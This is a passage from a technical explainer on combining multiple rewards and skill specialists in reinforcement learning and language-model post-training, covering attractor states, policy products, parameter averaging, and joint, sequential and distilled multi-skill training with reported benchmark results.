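The left side lets each learner pick its own action, while the right side makes them share one. The two sides are equal if the same action is best for every learner with a positive weight. So if one policy is best on every reward from every state, the optimal values add exactly. Otherwise, the sum can overestimate the value of states where the learners' best actions differ.

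*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that the agent may even wait forever. In the paper's example, the agent can complete one of two goals, which ends the task, or stay where it is. If each goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, each learner values staying at 0.9, because it expects to reach its own goal on the next step. The two values for staying add up to 1.8, while completing either goal scores 1. The same comparison arises at every step, so the agent never completes either goal. The paper calls such a state an attractor.

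A lower discount factor can prevent this by making later rewards count for less. In this example, anything below 0.5 is enough. Laroche and colleagues prove that a state can't be an attractor if every move is reversible, no reward is negative, and the discount factor is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four directions of movement, that limit is 1/3, which makes an agent very short-sighted.

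### Evaluating the policy the agent follows

The other remedy is to change what the learners estimate. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, updates an action value using the next action the agent actually takes, instead of the one with the highest value in that learner's own estimates. Russell and Zimdars found that the combined agent reaches the best policy for the summed reward if every learner uses Sarsa, but not if every learner uses Q-learning.

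In the settle-or-wait example, suppose the arbitrator chooses (1, 0) after waiting. The first learner then values waiting at 1 and the second values it at 0. If the arbitrator tosses a coin instead, both value it at 0.5. Either way, the values sum to 1, so the agent correctly settles for 1.2.

Laroche and colleagues prove a general version. Let $Q_\Sigma$ be the weighted sum of the learners' values, and let every learner assume that the next action will be the one with the highest $Q_\Sigma$. Adding up their estimates then gives

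$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\Sigma(s',a')\Big].$$

This is the equation for the optimal action values of an ordinary problem whose reward is the weighted sum, and it has only one solution. The proof requires every learner to see the full state, because otherwise a learner can't predict what the arbitrator will do.

Learners that agree on a policy don't necessarily reach a joint optimum. If they all assume that later actions will be random, their values add exactly, but the sum is the value of taking an action and then acting randomly. Laroche and colleagues point out that an agent that uses this sum would avoid crossing a bridge, because a random walker might fall off.

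They compared these approaches in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Pac-Man. The agent earns 1 for each fruit and loses 10 when a ghost touches it. Fruit can appear in 75 places, and each place has its own learner, which sees only the agent's position and whether that place has a fruit. With optimal values and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. With a discount factor of 0.4, it played almost perfectly, because heading for the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this game.

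Learners that tried to predict the combined agent's choices also played almost perfectly with a discount factor of 0.9, even though they didn't see the full state. With noise added to the rewards, these learners did better than the short-sighted ones, even when the noise in their rewards had 100 times the variance of the noise in the short-sighted learners' rewards.

Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, keep the flawed sum and train a neural network to correct it. In the settle-or-wait example, the right correction for waiting would be −1. They tested the method on managing a fishery with several boats and on a self-driving car that must avoid several pedestrians. In both cases it did better than the uncorrected sum and a policy trained from scratch on the whole problem.

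These repairs remove some of the independence that made separate learning attractive. The agent's behavior after waiting depends on the weights, so learners that evaluate the agent's real policy must update their values whenever the weights change. A correction learned for one set of weights may also be wrong for another.

### Reusing skills through their rewards

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021), in *The Option Keyboard*, avoid retraining by evaluating every known policy on every reward in advance. For any new weights, the agent can then calculate the weighted value of an action under each known policy $\pi_j$. It takes the action that maximises

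$$\max_j \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^{\pi_j}(s,a).$$

Each sum is exact because it uses a single policy. In the settle-or-wait example, one known policy waits and takes (1, 0), and the other waits and takes (0, 1). Waiting totals 1 under both, so the new agent settles for 1.2, which neither known policy would do.

The result is always at least as good as every known policy for the new weights, but it isn't always optimal. Suppose waiting also made it possible to choose (0.7, 0.7). Neither known policy would choose that, so waiting would still have a value of 1 under both, and the agent would take 1.2 instead of waiting for 1.4. With $d$ skills and a reward for each, the method also has to store $d^2$ sets of action values.

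The skills can last for many steps, and their rewards also determine when each skill stops. Barreto and colleagues compare the skills to piano keys and their combinations to chords. Adding the reward for grasping to the reward for walking encourages a robot to do both at once, and subtracting the grasping reward encourages it to walk without grasping anything. Barreto and colleagues argue that combining rewards is more reliable than mixing behaviours, because two good ways of grasping an object may fail when mixed.

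### When multiplying policies is exact

Language models trained with a KL penalty can be combined exactly without storing any action values. As shown earlier, the best policy for a reward $R_i$ on a single prompt is

$$\pi_i(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R_i(y)/\beta}}{Z_i},$$

where $y$ is a complete response. Rearranging this recovers the reward from the trained policy:

$$R_i(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z_i.$$

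The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it doesn't affect which responses are better. The best policy for the weighted sum of rewards is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\sum_i w_i R_i(y)/\beta}$. Substituting the recovered rewards gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{Z} \prod_i \left(\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{w_i}.$$

The policy for the weighted sum is the reference model's probability multiplied, for each specialist, by the ratio of the specialist's probability to the reference model's, raised to the power of that specialist's weight. If the weights add up to 1, the reference model's probability cancels and only the specialists' probabilities remain.

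The formula is exact if the policy class is unrestricted, each specialist is the true optimum for its reward, and all of them use the same reference model and the same $\beta$. It works because the specialists' probabilities contain information about even the responses they rarely give. In the example with three actions, a specialist trained without a penalty would always take the first or the third action, so its behaviour would reveal nothing about the second. With a penalty, each specialist gives the second action a higher probability than its lowest-reward action, and the product of the specialists' ratios shows that the second action is the best compromise.

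### One token at a time

There are far too many possible responses to calculate the product for each one, so in practice a language model applies the formula one token at a time. It multiplies the specialists' probabilities for each possible next token, then rescales the products to add up to 1. This can bring back the settle-or-wait error, because a specialist's probability for the next token depends on how that specialist would continue the response.

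We can treat the example as a short text. The first token is either "settle", which ends the response, or "wait", which leads to a second token that earns (1, 0) or (0, 1). Suppose the reference model gives each of the three complete responses a probability of one third, both rewards have a weight of 1, and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Policy | Settle | Wait, then (1, 0) | Wait, then (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
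| Specialist for the first reward | 1.8% | 98.2% | below 0.01% |
| Specialist for the second reward | 1.8% | below 0.01% | 98.2% |
| Product over whole responses | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Product one token at a time | 0.07% | 49.97% | 49.97% |

Both specialists almost always start with "wait", so multiplying their probabilities for the first token makes "wait" nearly certain, even though their preferred responses differ from the second token on. Multiplying their probabilities for whole responses avoids the mistake of favoring "wait", because each specialist gives a very low probability to the response the other prefers.

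Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, measured how much this matters by sampling responses with the token-by-token method and reweighting them to match the exact product, using three combinations of two, four and eight rewards. The reweighting changed the average reward by at most 0.03 standard deviations. It also moved the result slightly further from a model trained directly on the combined reward.

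These rewards measured features of the text, such as vocabulary diversity and sentence length. The error may have been small because a single word rarely commits a response to one of these features at the expense of another. The error could be larger if the first few words commit the model to a plan, as "wait" does.

### Predicting the result of a training run

Hamidieh and colleagues also tested whether the product predicts the result of reinforcement learning. They trained specialists on separate rewards, combined the specialists, and compared the combination with a new model trained on the weighted sum of the rewards. Most of the models had 0.6 billion parameters.

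They trained one group of specialists with GRPO on 20 text features and another on the same features with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse responses. They trained other groups on reward models' scores with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older policy-gradient method. The table gives the median reward error and median relative distance for combinations with known weights. A reward error of 0 means the product gained as much reward as the newly trained model, and an error of 1 means it was as far off as the reference model. The relative distance is the product's KL divergence from the newly trained model, divided by the reference model's.

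| Specialists | Combinations | Reward error | Relative distance | Product closer than reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, text features | 32 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 32 of 32 |
| DPO, text features | 32 | 0.21 | 1.05 | 13 of 32 |
| PPO, four general reward models | 8 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 8 of 8 |
| PPO, helpfulness and harmlessness | 3 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 3 of 3 |

For nine of the GRPO combinations, the researchers repeated the training with a different random seed. The product and the second run had the same median reward error, but the second run had the smaller error on six of the nine.

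Two models can earn similar rewards and still behave differently. The DPO products earned about the same reward as the newly trained model, but in most cases they were further from it than the reference model was. In the GRPO group, the single specialist with the largest weight matched the newly trained model's reward about as well as the product did.

Tests that measured two behaviours separately are more convincing. On mathematics problems, the researchers combined a specialist trained for correct answers with one trained for short answers, using three different weightings. The combined model was within 1.3 percentage points of the newly trained model's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. The best single specialist was off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens.

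The formula needed an adjustment for specialists trained with GRPO and DPO. Both methods discard the scale of the reward, so a model trained on a mixture of rewards moves about as far from the reference model as one trained on a single reward. But the specialists' changes partly cancelled out when averaged, so the researchers scaled up the combined change by a factor calculated from the specialists alone. Without this factor, the product underestimated the effect of training, especially when it combined many rewards.

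The researchers also tried to predict the result of training on rewards that no specialist had learned. They estimated the weights from a small set of scored responses and checked how well the specialists fit the new reward. Among the GRPO specialists, the product recovered a median of 55% of the reward gain when the fit was good and 22% when it was poor.

In one test, five specialists trained on small reward models predicted the effect of training on a much larger reward model from the same family. On 325 of 347 prompts, their product was closer to the trained model than a second training run was. That could save a lot of computation, but it is a single case, and Hamidieh and colleagues warn that a small set of responses may miss rare ways of exploiting the new reward. They haven't tested the method on large models.

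### Averaging the parameters

Multiplying probabilities means running every specialist for each token. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, instead average the specialists' parameters to make one model. If $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters of specialist $i$, the combined model has parameters

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The designer can choose them after training and change them without training again.

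The method relies on two hypotheses. One is that the averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the same weighted average of the specialists' scores. The other is that varying the $\lambda_i$ traces out the whole Pareto front. Neither is generally true of neural networks. Rame and colleagues prove that both hold approximately in a simplified case where each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters and the rewards share the same principal directions of curvature.

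They also require all specialists to start from the same pre-trained model, which keeps their parameters close together. A neural network isn't a linear function of its parameters, but it is often nearly linear over small changes in them. Averaging the parameters of similar specialists is therefore often close to averaging their logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities for the next token. Averaging the logits is the same as raising each specialist's probabilities to a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, then multiplying them token by token and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

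Rame and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 7 billion parameters, using pairs of reward models. When they averaged two specialists in different proportions, the results lay above the straight line between the specialists' scores, as the first hypothesis predicts. They then compared the front from averaging with the front from training a separate model on each of several weighted sums. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better.

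| Task | Averaged parameters | Trained on weighted sums |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Averaging did slightly worse on news and slightly better on Reddit posts, with only two training runs for each task. This only partly supports the second hypothesis, because nobody knows the true Pareto front and both methods could miss the same good policies.

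*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found a larger gap between averaging and the token-by-token product. Shi and colleagues trained specialists for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on all three, the product earned 12.8% more reward overall than the averaged model, and it also did better on each pair of rewards. However, it balanced harmlessness with humour less well than direct training on the weighted sum did. The paper also proves that, with a KL penalty, the best policy for a weighted sum may not be among the averaged models.

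Most of these tests combined rewards for the same prompts. In theory, skills with separate prompts should be easier to combine. A coding reward doesn't score answers to mathematics prompts, so the KL penalty would keep an ideal coding specialist identical to the reference model on those prompts. Its ratio in the product would be 1 there, and with a weight of 1 on each reward, the product would answer every prompt exactly as the relevant specialist does. But when skills share parameters, training on code can also change a specialist's mathematics answers, and merging or distilling the specialists into one model doesn't automatically undo that change.

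Hamidieh and colleagues haven't tested specialists trained on different sets of prompts. Shi and colleagues combined three models aimed at different goals, including safety and coding. Their best combination almost eliminated toxic responses on one test and improved results in coding, mathematics and reasoning by 7.9% to 33.3%. But they chose it after trying several weightings, and the models came from supervised training and DPO, so the result doesn't show how well specialists trained by reinforcement learning in different domains would combine.

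## Do language models trained on many skills at once match single-skill specialists?

In theory, skills with separate prompts don't have to compete, but in a real model they can interfere with each other because they share parameters. Researchers measure this interference by comparing one model trained on all the skills at once with specialists, each trained on one skill from the same starting model.

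Nobody knows the highest score a language model could achieve on each skill, so researchers use the specialist's score as a substitute. The specialist and the joint model have the same architecture, so if the joint model scores clearly lower on a skill, a better score was achievable and the joint model is not a shared optimum. A joint model that matches or beats every specialist may still fall short of the best achievable scores, because the specialists may have stopped training too early or lacked something that practice on another skill would have taught them.

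### A joint model that beat most of its specialists

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes an experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba. The researchers fine-tuned it on 14 million examples, then used GRPO to train five specialists in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and agent tasks that call tools. Each specialist trained for 400 steps of 128 prompts. The joint model trained for 1,000 steps on all five sets of prompts mixed together. The table also includes a model distilled from the five specialists, using a method explained below.

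| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist in that skill | Joint training | Distilled specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (mathematics) | 56.04 | 77.66 | 81.20 | 80.57 |
| AIME'25 (mathematics) | 51.30 | 70.42 | 73.39 | 74.48 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 55.92 | 65.00 | 63.21 | 63.31 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 52.00 | 58.86 | 56.57 | 58.86 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (science) | 5.75 | 6.26 | 7.18 | 7.25 |
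| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.68 | 53.79 | 53.62 | 55.18 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 79.48 | 90.94 | 93.53 | 93.90 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 38.44 | 59.52 | 61.22 | 59.18 |
| BFCL v3 (tool calls) | 50.05 | 59.14 | 60.74 | 61.37 |
| Average | 47.96 | 60.18 | 61.18 | 61.57 |

The joint model beat the relevant specialist on six of the nine benchmarks. It scored below the coding specialist by 1.8 points on LiveCodeBench v5 and 2.3 points on v6, and below the science specialist by 0.2 points on GPQA-Diamond. The v6 gap is less certain than the v5 gap because each model tried each of the 175 v6 problems only once, so 2.3 points is a difference of four problems. The v5 scores average eight attempts per problem.

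The specialists had not reached the limit of what this model could learn. On GPQA-Diamond, the mathematics specialist scored 58.46, well above the science specialist. The instruction-following specialist raised the AIME'24 score from 56.04 to 67.81, although its reinforcement learning included no mathematics. None of the other four specialists improved the tool-calling score by even one point, yet the joint model beat the agent specialist at tool calling. Training on other skills seems to help with tool calls only if the model also practises tool calls.

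The joint model achieved this with less training on each skill. If its batches reflected the sizes of the five datasets, it trained on about 32,000 mathematics prompts and 15,000 agent prompts, while each specialist trained on 51,200. Joint training also took only 10,051 GPU hours, 58.3% of the 17,230 needed to train the five specialists and distil them. When the researchers cut each specialist to 200 steps, so that both approaches used 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the merged specialists averaged 57.03 and the joint model 61.18.

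These averages hide some interference. The mathematics specialist and the joint model each made 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME'25. The gains from joint training outweighed the losses, with the success rate rising from 5% to 55% on one problem and falling from 81% to 58% on another.

The joint model also got worse at a skill that no reward measured, judging whether its own written reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. Its average score on this test fell from 83.3 before reinforcement learning to 58.1 after joint training, while the distilled model scored 81.0. The joint model followed the IFEval instructions correctly about 94% of the time but scored only 27.5 when judging its reasoning on them. So in most cases it either rejected reasoning behind a correct answer or gave no readable verdict, which the researchers counted as a rejection. Some of the drop may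 therefore reflect a failure to follow the test's format.

### Forgetting when skills come one after another

Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, found more interference. They used Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a model of the same size that could already reason at length, and four skills: mathematics, coding, question answering and creative writing. They trained a specialist in each skill, a joint model on equal amounts of all four, and a sequential model that learned one skill after another. The table's indented rows track the sequential model.

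| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Questions | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.19 | 29.57 | 60.64 | 82.44 | 53.96 |
| Specialists, each on its own skill | 66.84 | 52.67 | 63.31 | 86.24 | 67.27 |
| Joint training | 64.80 | 48.61 | 62.11 | 86.97 | 65.62 |
| – after coding | 59.63 | 52.67 | 60.89 | 82.40 | 63.90 |
| – then mathematics | 66.49 | 50.69 | 60.52 | 81.44 | 64.79 |
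| – then question answering | 59.90 | 50.99 | 62.34 | 81.79 | 63.76 |
| – then creative writing | 57.66 | 50.47 | 62.34 | 86.52 | 64.25 |
| – then mathematics again, briefly | 66.04 | 51.05 | 62.49 | 85.96 | 66.39 |

Training on coding alone raised the mathematics score by 16 points. Mathematics training raised it to 66.49, but the two later stages lowered it to 57.66. Each stage of sequential training gives every earlier reward a weight of zero, so the process doesn't maximise a weighted sum of all the rewards. While the model was learning to answer questions, its reward didn't penalise it for getting worse at mathematics.

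The loss depended on the skills and the order in which they were trained. Training on question answering caused most of the loss in mathematics. When creative writing came directly after mathematics, the mathematics score was 67.16, slightly above the specialist's. Training on mathematics after question answering lowered the question-answering score by only 0.3 points.

Joint training avoided most of the forgetting, but the joint model still scored below the specialists in mathematics, coding and question answering. The largest gap was again in coding, at 4.1 points.

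### A conflict that whole-model gradients miss

Researchers often look for interference between skills by comparing their gradients. Each skill's gradient is the direction in which a small parameter change improves that skill fastest. If two gradients point in opposite directions, improving one skill harms the other, but if they are at right angles, a small step on one skill has almost no effect on the other.

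Ding and colleagues measured the angle between the mathematics and question-answering gradients throughout joint training. Across the whole model, it stayed close to a right angle, but the gradients consistently conflicted in some modules and agreed in others. Conflict and agreement can cancel out when the angle is measured across the whole model. For example, if one skill's gradient is (1, 1) and the other's is (1, −1), the gradients are at right angles overall, but they agree on the first parameter and conflict on the second.

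Training also barely moved between 77% and 89% of each specialist's parameters. Ding and colleagues identified the 10% of neurons that training had changed most in each specialist and found little overlap between skills. But mathematics and question answering often used the same neurons. Of the neurons among the most active 10% for at least one of the two skills, about half were among the most active 10% for both. Question-answering training could therefore harm mathematics by changing neurons that mathematics relied on, even if mathematics training had hardly changed them.

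The direction of the changes mattered too. In neurons that had changed strongly in both specialists, the coding and mathematics changes mostly agreed. The mathematics and question-answering changes conflicted in layers 3 to 6 and agreed in layers 14 to 21.

To explain how a small change can do so much harm, Ding and colleagues use the curvature of the loss, a quantity that rises as performance gets worse. Let $L$ be the mathematics loss, $\theta$ the parameters after mathematics training, and $\delta$ the change that later training makes. Then

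$$L(\theta + \delta) - L(\theta) = g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \bar{H}\,\delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $\theta$, and $\bar{H}$ is an average of its second derivatives along the path from $\theta$ to $\theta + \delta$. After successful mathematics training, $g$ should be close to zero, so the damage comes mainly from the second term. That term is large if the later change moves the parameters in a direction where the loss curves steeply.

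Suppose a model has only two parameters, and its mathematics loss is $\frac{1}{2}(x^2 + 100y^2)$, where $x$ and $y$ are how far the parameters have moved since mathematics training ended, when the gradient was zero. If question-answering training then increases both by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.505, of which 0.5 comes from $y$. Resetting $y$ alone would remove 99% of the increase and keep the whole change in $x$.

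Ding and colleagues tried this kind of reset on the real model. They scored each neuron by how active it was for both skills, how much question-answering training had changed it, and how strongly the two skills' changes conflicted there. Resetting the top 1.3% of neurons to their earlier values recovered 20.4% of the mathematics performance lost in the question-answering stage, while resetting random neurons recovered none. A larger reset of 9.8% of units, including the attention layers, recovered 57.4% and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points.

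This is good evidence that the damage is concentrated, but weaker evidence about which neurons it affects. Choosing neurons by activity alone also recovered 20.4%, as long as the number of reset neurons in each layer stayed the same. The choice of layers may therefore matter more than the choice of neurons within them.

The evidence for the curvature explanation is also mixed. After mathematics training, the loss had 4.5 to 7.4 times as much curvature in the direction of the larger reset as in comparable random directions. But by the end of question-answering training, the curvature in that direction was negative, which could not happen if the loss stayed bowl-shaped, as in the two-parameter example. Also, the gradient angles were measured in joint training, while most of the forgetting happened in sequential training.

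### A short repair

The two-parameter example also suggests why a little more mathematics training might repair the damage without undoing later skills. Gradient descent on the mathematics loss with a step size of 0.005 halves $y$ at every step but shrinks $x$ by only 0.5%. After five steps, 99% of the damage is gone, but more than 97% of the change in $x$ remains. If the improvement in question answering comes from $x$, almost all of that improvement remains too.

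The real model behaved similarly. When Ding and colleagues gave the final sequential model 135 more steps of mathematics training, its mathematics score rose from 57.66 to 66.04. Coding and question answering improved slightly, and creative writing fell by 0.6 points. Additional training on all four skills together raised the mathematics score only to 63.54. In a separate test, additional coding training began to harm mathematics performance when it ran longer.

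The repaired model had a higher average score than the joint model, 66.39 against 65.62, but remained slightly below the specialist in every skill. It had also trained for longer, about 1,350 steps compared with 1,035. Each result comes from a single training run, so the difference between the two averages could be chance. The recovery of more than eight points in mathematics is much less likely to be chance. When Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment on a model from Microsoft's Phi family, question-answering training lowered the mathematics score by only 0.6 points, and a 45-step refresh raised it above its earlier level.

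### Why the studies disagree

Joint training did worse in a third comparison. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) trained specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following from Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B model. Their joint model scored below each specialist in that specialist's skill. The table shows how much of the specialists' average improvement each joint model achieved.

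| Study | Starting model | Specialists | Joint model | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To Mix or To Merge* | 47.96 | 60.18 | 61.18 | 108% |
| Ding and colleagues | 53.96 | 67.27 | 65.62 | 88% |
| Gao and colleagues | 25.67 | 32.35 | 28.96 | 49% |

Ding and colleagues' joint model scored 2.0 points below the mathematics specialist, which conflicts with the gains of 3.0 and 3.5 points on the AIME tests in *To Mix or To Merge*. The 8.8-point loss in mathematics that Ding and colleagues also report doesn't conflict with that paper, because it comes from sequential training.

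One likely reason is that the specialists had different amounts of training. In *To Mix or To Merge*, each specialist trained for 400 steps, or 51,200 prompts. Ding and colleagues trained each specialist until it stopped improving, then kept the version that did best on its own skill. Their mathematics specialist had by then processed about 134,000 prompts, counting repeats. A specialist trained this way is harder to match. The selection method also favored the specialists, because the researchers had to choose the version of the joint model with the best average over all four skills, even if those skills peaked at different times.

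The studies also differ in their starting models, data and mixtures of skills, so they can't show how much each factor contributed. A clearer test would vary only how long the specialists train.

In all three studies, the joint model scored about two to four points lower on coding than the coding specialist. The reason is unclear. Limited capacity may have contributed, since the models had only three or four billion parameters, but none of the comparisons varied model size.

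### Merging specialists

Instead of training jointly, a developer can average the specialists' parameters, as Rame and colleagues did. With five specialists and equal weights, the merged model gets a fifth of each specialist's change to the starting model. If the specialists mostly change different parameters, this weakens every skill. Task arithmetic multiplies each change by a larger number that the developer chooses. TIES-merging also discards small changes, and where specialists change a parameter in opposite directions, it uses only the changes in the dominant direction.

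In *To Mix or To Merge*, simple averaging scored 53.74, task arithmetic 60.22 and TIES-merging 61.00. The best merged model was almost as good as the joint model and needed no further training once the specialists were trained. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, task arithmetic achieved 71.7% of the specialists' improvement, compared with 49.3% for joint training.

Merging can also improve one skill while weakening another. *To Mix or To Merge* reports that a model merged from only the mathematics and coding specialists scored 80.29 on AIME'24, above the mathematics specialist's 77.66, but 60.42 on LiveCodeBench v5, below the coding specialist's 65.00.

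### Distilling several specialists into one model

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation uses the specialists as teachers for a new model, the student. Distillation means training a student to reproduce a teacher's probabilities. "On-policy" means that the student learns from text it has written itself. The method has five steps:

1. The developer trains one specialist per skill by reinforcement learning, usually from the same starting model.
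2. The student, often a fresh copy of that starting model, receives a prompt from a mixture of all the skills and writes a response.
3. The prompt's label selects the specialist in that skill.
4. The specialist reads the student's response and computes how likely it would have been to choose each possible token at every position.
5. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

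For example, if the student gave a token a probability of 0.3, the update makes the token more likely if the specialist gives it 0.6 and less likely if the specialist gives it 0.1. A response of 10,000 tokens therefore provides 10,000 corrections, whereas a reward for the final answer provides one number. The student also learns how to continue from its own mistakes, which it might never see in text written by the specialist.

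Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, write the quantity to minimise as

$$\sum_d \alpha_d\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_d,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_d(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_d$ is the specialist in skill $d$, $\alpha_d$ is the share of prompts from that skill, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$.

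This is still a weighted sum, but of distances from teachers instead of rewards. If the student can copy the right specialist on every prompt, all the distances reach their minimum of zero together, whatever the weights. The student then matches each specialist at its own skill. It maximizes all the rewards at once only if each specialist is the best possible at its skill.

The method also avoids the error that can arise from multiplying several specialists' probabilities one token at a time, because only one specialist scores each response.

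### Why developers use distillation instead of one summed reward

Gao and colleagues list several recent models trained with multi-teacher distillation, including Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek-V4 (with more than ten teachers), and Kimi K3 (with nine, covering different skills and amounts of reasoning). NVIDIA used the method in Nemotron-Cascade 2 to recover abilities the model had lost during sequential reinforcement learning.

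One reason is that different skills need different kinds of training. The South Korean internet company NAVER used the method for a medical model, KMed-31B (NAVER, 2026). Exam questions and diagnoses have correct answers, but a conversation with a patient doesn't, so another language model has to grade it against a list of criteria. When NAVER fine-tuned its starting model on consultations, it got better at health conversations but worse at two tests of medical knowledge and diagnosis, even with exam questions mixed into the training data.

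NAVER then trained four specialists, each with its own reward and settings, and distilled them into one model. Without extended reasoning, the model's score on HealthBench Hard, a test of health conversations, rose from 22.95 to 41.87, and none of its four multiple-choice scores fell. The comparison with fine-tuning shows the kind of trade-off NAVER was trying to avoid, but it isn't a direct test against joint reinforcement learning.

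Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives further reasons. Upstage trained twelve specialists for a model with 250 billion parameters, covering reasoning, agent tasks, and qualities such as safety and following instructions. In the final stage, it trained the student only to match the right specialist, with no reward for correct answers. Upstage therefore didn't have to weight a reward against the distillation term, and the student had no reward to exploit in that stage.

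The choice also saved computation. GRPO has to compare several responses to each prompt, but distillation can learn from one, so the same amount of generated text covers more prompts. Adding specialists doesn't increase the scoring work either, because only one of them scores each response.

Upstage argues that a separate reward for the student would be largely redundant, since each specialist has already learned from one. The company accepts that leaving it out makes the student less likely to surpass the specialists. Its published results compare the finished model with other companies' models, not with the twelve specialists, so they don't show how much of each skill the student kept.

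Distillation does not always have a clear advantage over joint training. In *To Mix or To Merge*, it scored only 0.4 points higher on average and took much more training in total, because the specialists had to be trained first. A developer who already has the specialists would need less extra training.

### Balance problems in distillation

Gao and colleagues found that a simple version of multi-teacher distillation achieved only 35.6% of their specialists' improvement, less than joint training did. The teachers did not cause this shortfall, because three separate students, each distilled from one specialist, together achieved 88.0% of the improvement.

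Disagreement between the teachers was not the main cause either. The researchers had all three teachers score the same text and found strong disagreement on only 0.62% of tokens. Removing the tokens with the most disagreement from training lowered the student's score.

A larger problem was the difference in response length between skills. About 20% of the prompts were for instruction following, but their responses averaged 409 tokens, while those for mathematics and coding averaged about 10,500. The training loss weighted every token equally, so instruction following made up only 1% of it. The combined student also fell furthest behind the separate students on instruction following.

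Gao and colleagues changed three things. They weighted tokens so that each skill counted for a third of the loss, which multiplied the weight of each instruction-following token by about 33. They then shifted weight during training towards skills in which the student was still far from its teacher. Giving more weight to skills with smaller gaps made training collapse after 74 steps. Finally, when they made several updates from one batch of responses, they recalculated the student's probabilities before each update instead of reusing old ones.

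With all three changes, the student achieved 83.4% of the specialists' improvement. Part of this gain came from a different training set-up with larger batches, in which the simple version already achieved 54%, so the fairer comparison is between 54% and 83%, still a large difference. The final student matched the specialist in coding but remained behind by 1.8 points in mathematics and 1.5 in instruction following.

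### What matching the teachers leaves out

A student that copies its teachers perfectly also inherits their limits. This matters most when the student is larger than they are. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, use specialists to guide a student without making them its target. The student trains on the ordinary reward, and the specialist only changes the size of some updates. If $\mathbf{g}$ is the student's own gradient for a token and $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction in which reinforcement learning had changed the specialist's preferences at that point in the text, the new gradient is

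$$\tilde{\mathbf{g}} = \mathbf{g} + \lambda\,(\mathbf{d}^\top \mathbf{g})\,\mathbf{d},$$

where $\mathbf{d}$ has length 1 and $\lambda$ is not negative. This enlarges the part of the update that lies along the specialist's direction, whether the student is moving with the specialist or against it. If the student's own gradient is zero, so is the new one, so the specialist can't pull the student away from a solution that the reward supports.

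Park and colleagues trained a student model with 8 billion parameters on logic puzzles and similar tasks, guided by four specialists with about 4 billion parameters each. The student reached the specialists' level with 55% fewer updates than joint training needed, and eventually beat all four. But it was about twice their size, so beating them doesn't show that it reached a joint optimum for an 8-billion-parameter model.

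A student model that matches its teachers on familiar tasks may still do worse on other tasks. Wang and colleagues trained mathematics specialists from Qwen3-8B on three datasets of different difficulty, then distilled various combinations of them into student models. The students nearly matched their teachers on the easier benchmarks. On harder competition problems, students with several teachers scored an average of 11.2 points below the starting model, and jointly trained models scored 15.7 points below it.

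Wang and colleagues sorted the benchmarks in a way that exaggerates this loss. They put a benchmark in the harder group if at least one specialist had fallen to 97% or less of the starting model's score, so some of the teachers had already got worse on these problems. In a more convincing test, the same 8-billion-parameter student learned from a different teacher, Qwen3-32B, a larger model that was generally better than the starting model. The student reached 99.3% of its teacher's score on the easier benchmarks but still scored 3.7% below the starting model on the harder ones. The loss disappeared when Wang and colleagues combined stronger teachers with broader training data.

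They also tested tasks that require two skills at once, such as answering questions about a large body of code, which requires coding and handling long texts. After learning from a teacher in each skill, the student improved on all three benchmarks that tested the skills separately. On the combined task, it did about as well as the starting model and worse than either teacher. Across three such pairs of skills, students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher on the combined tasks. The training data covered each skill separately, so no term in the weighted sum measured how well the student could use them together.

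## Why do the weights often fail to set the balance they name?

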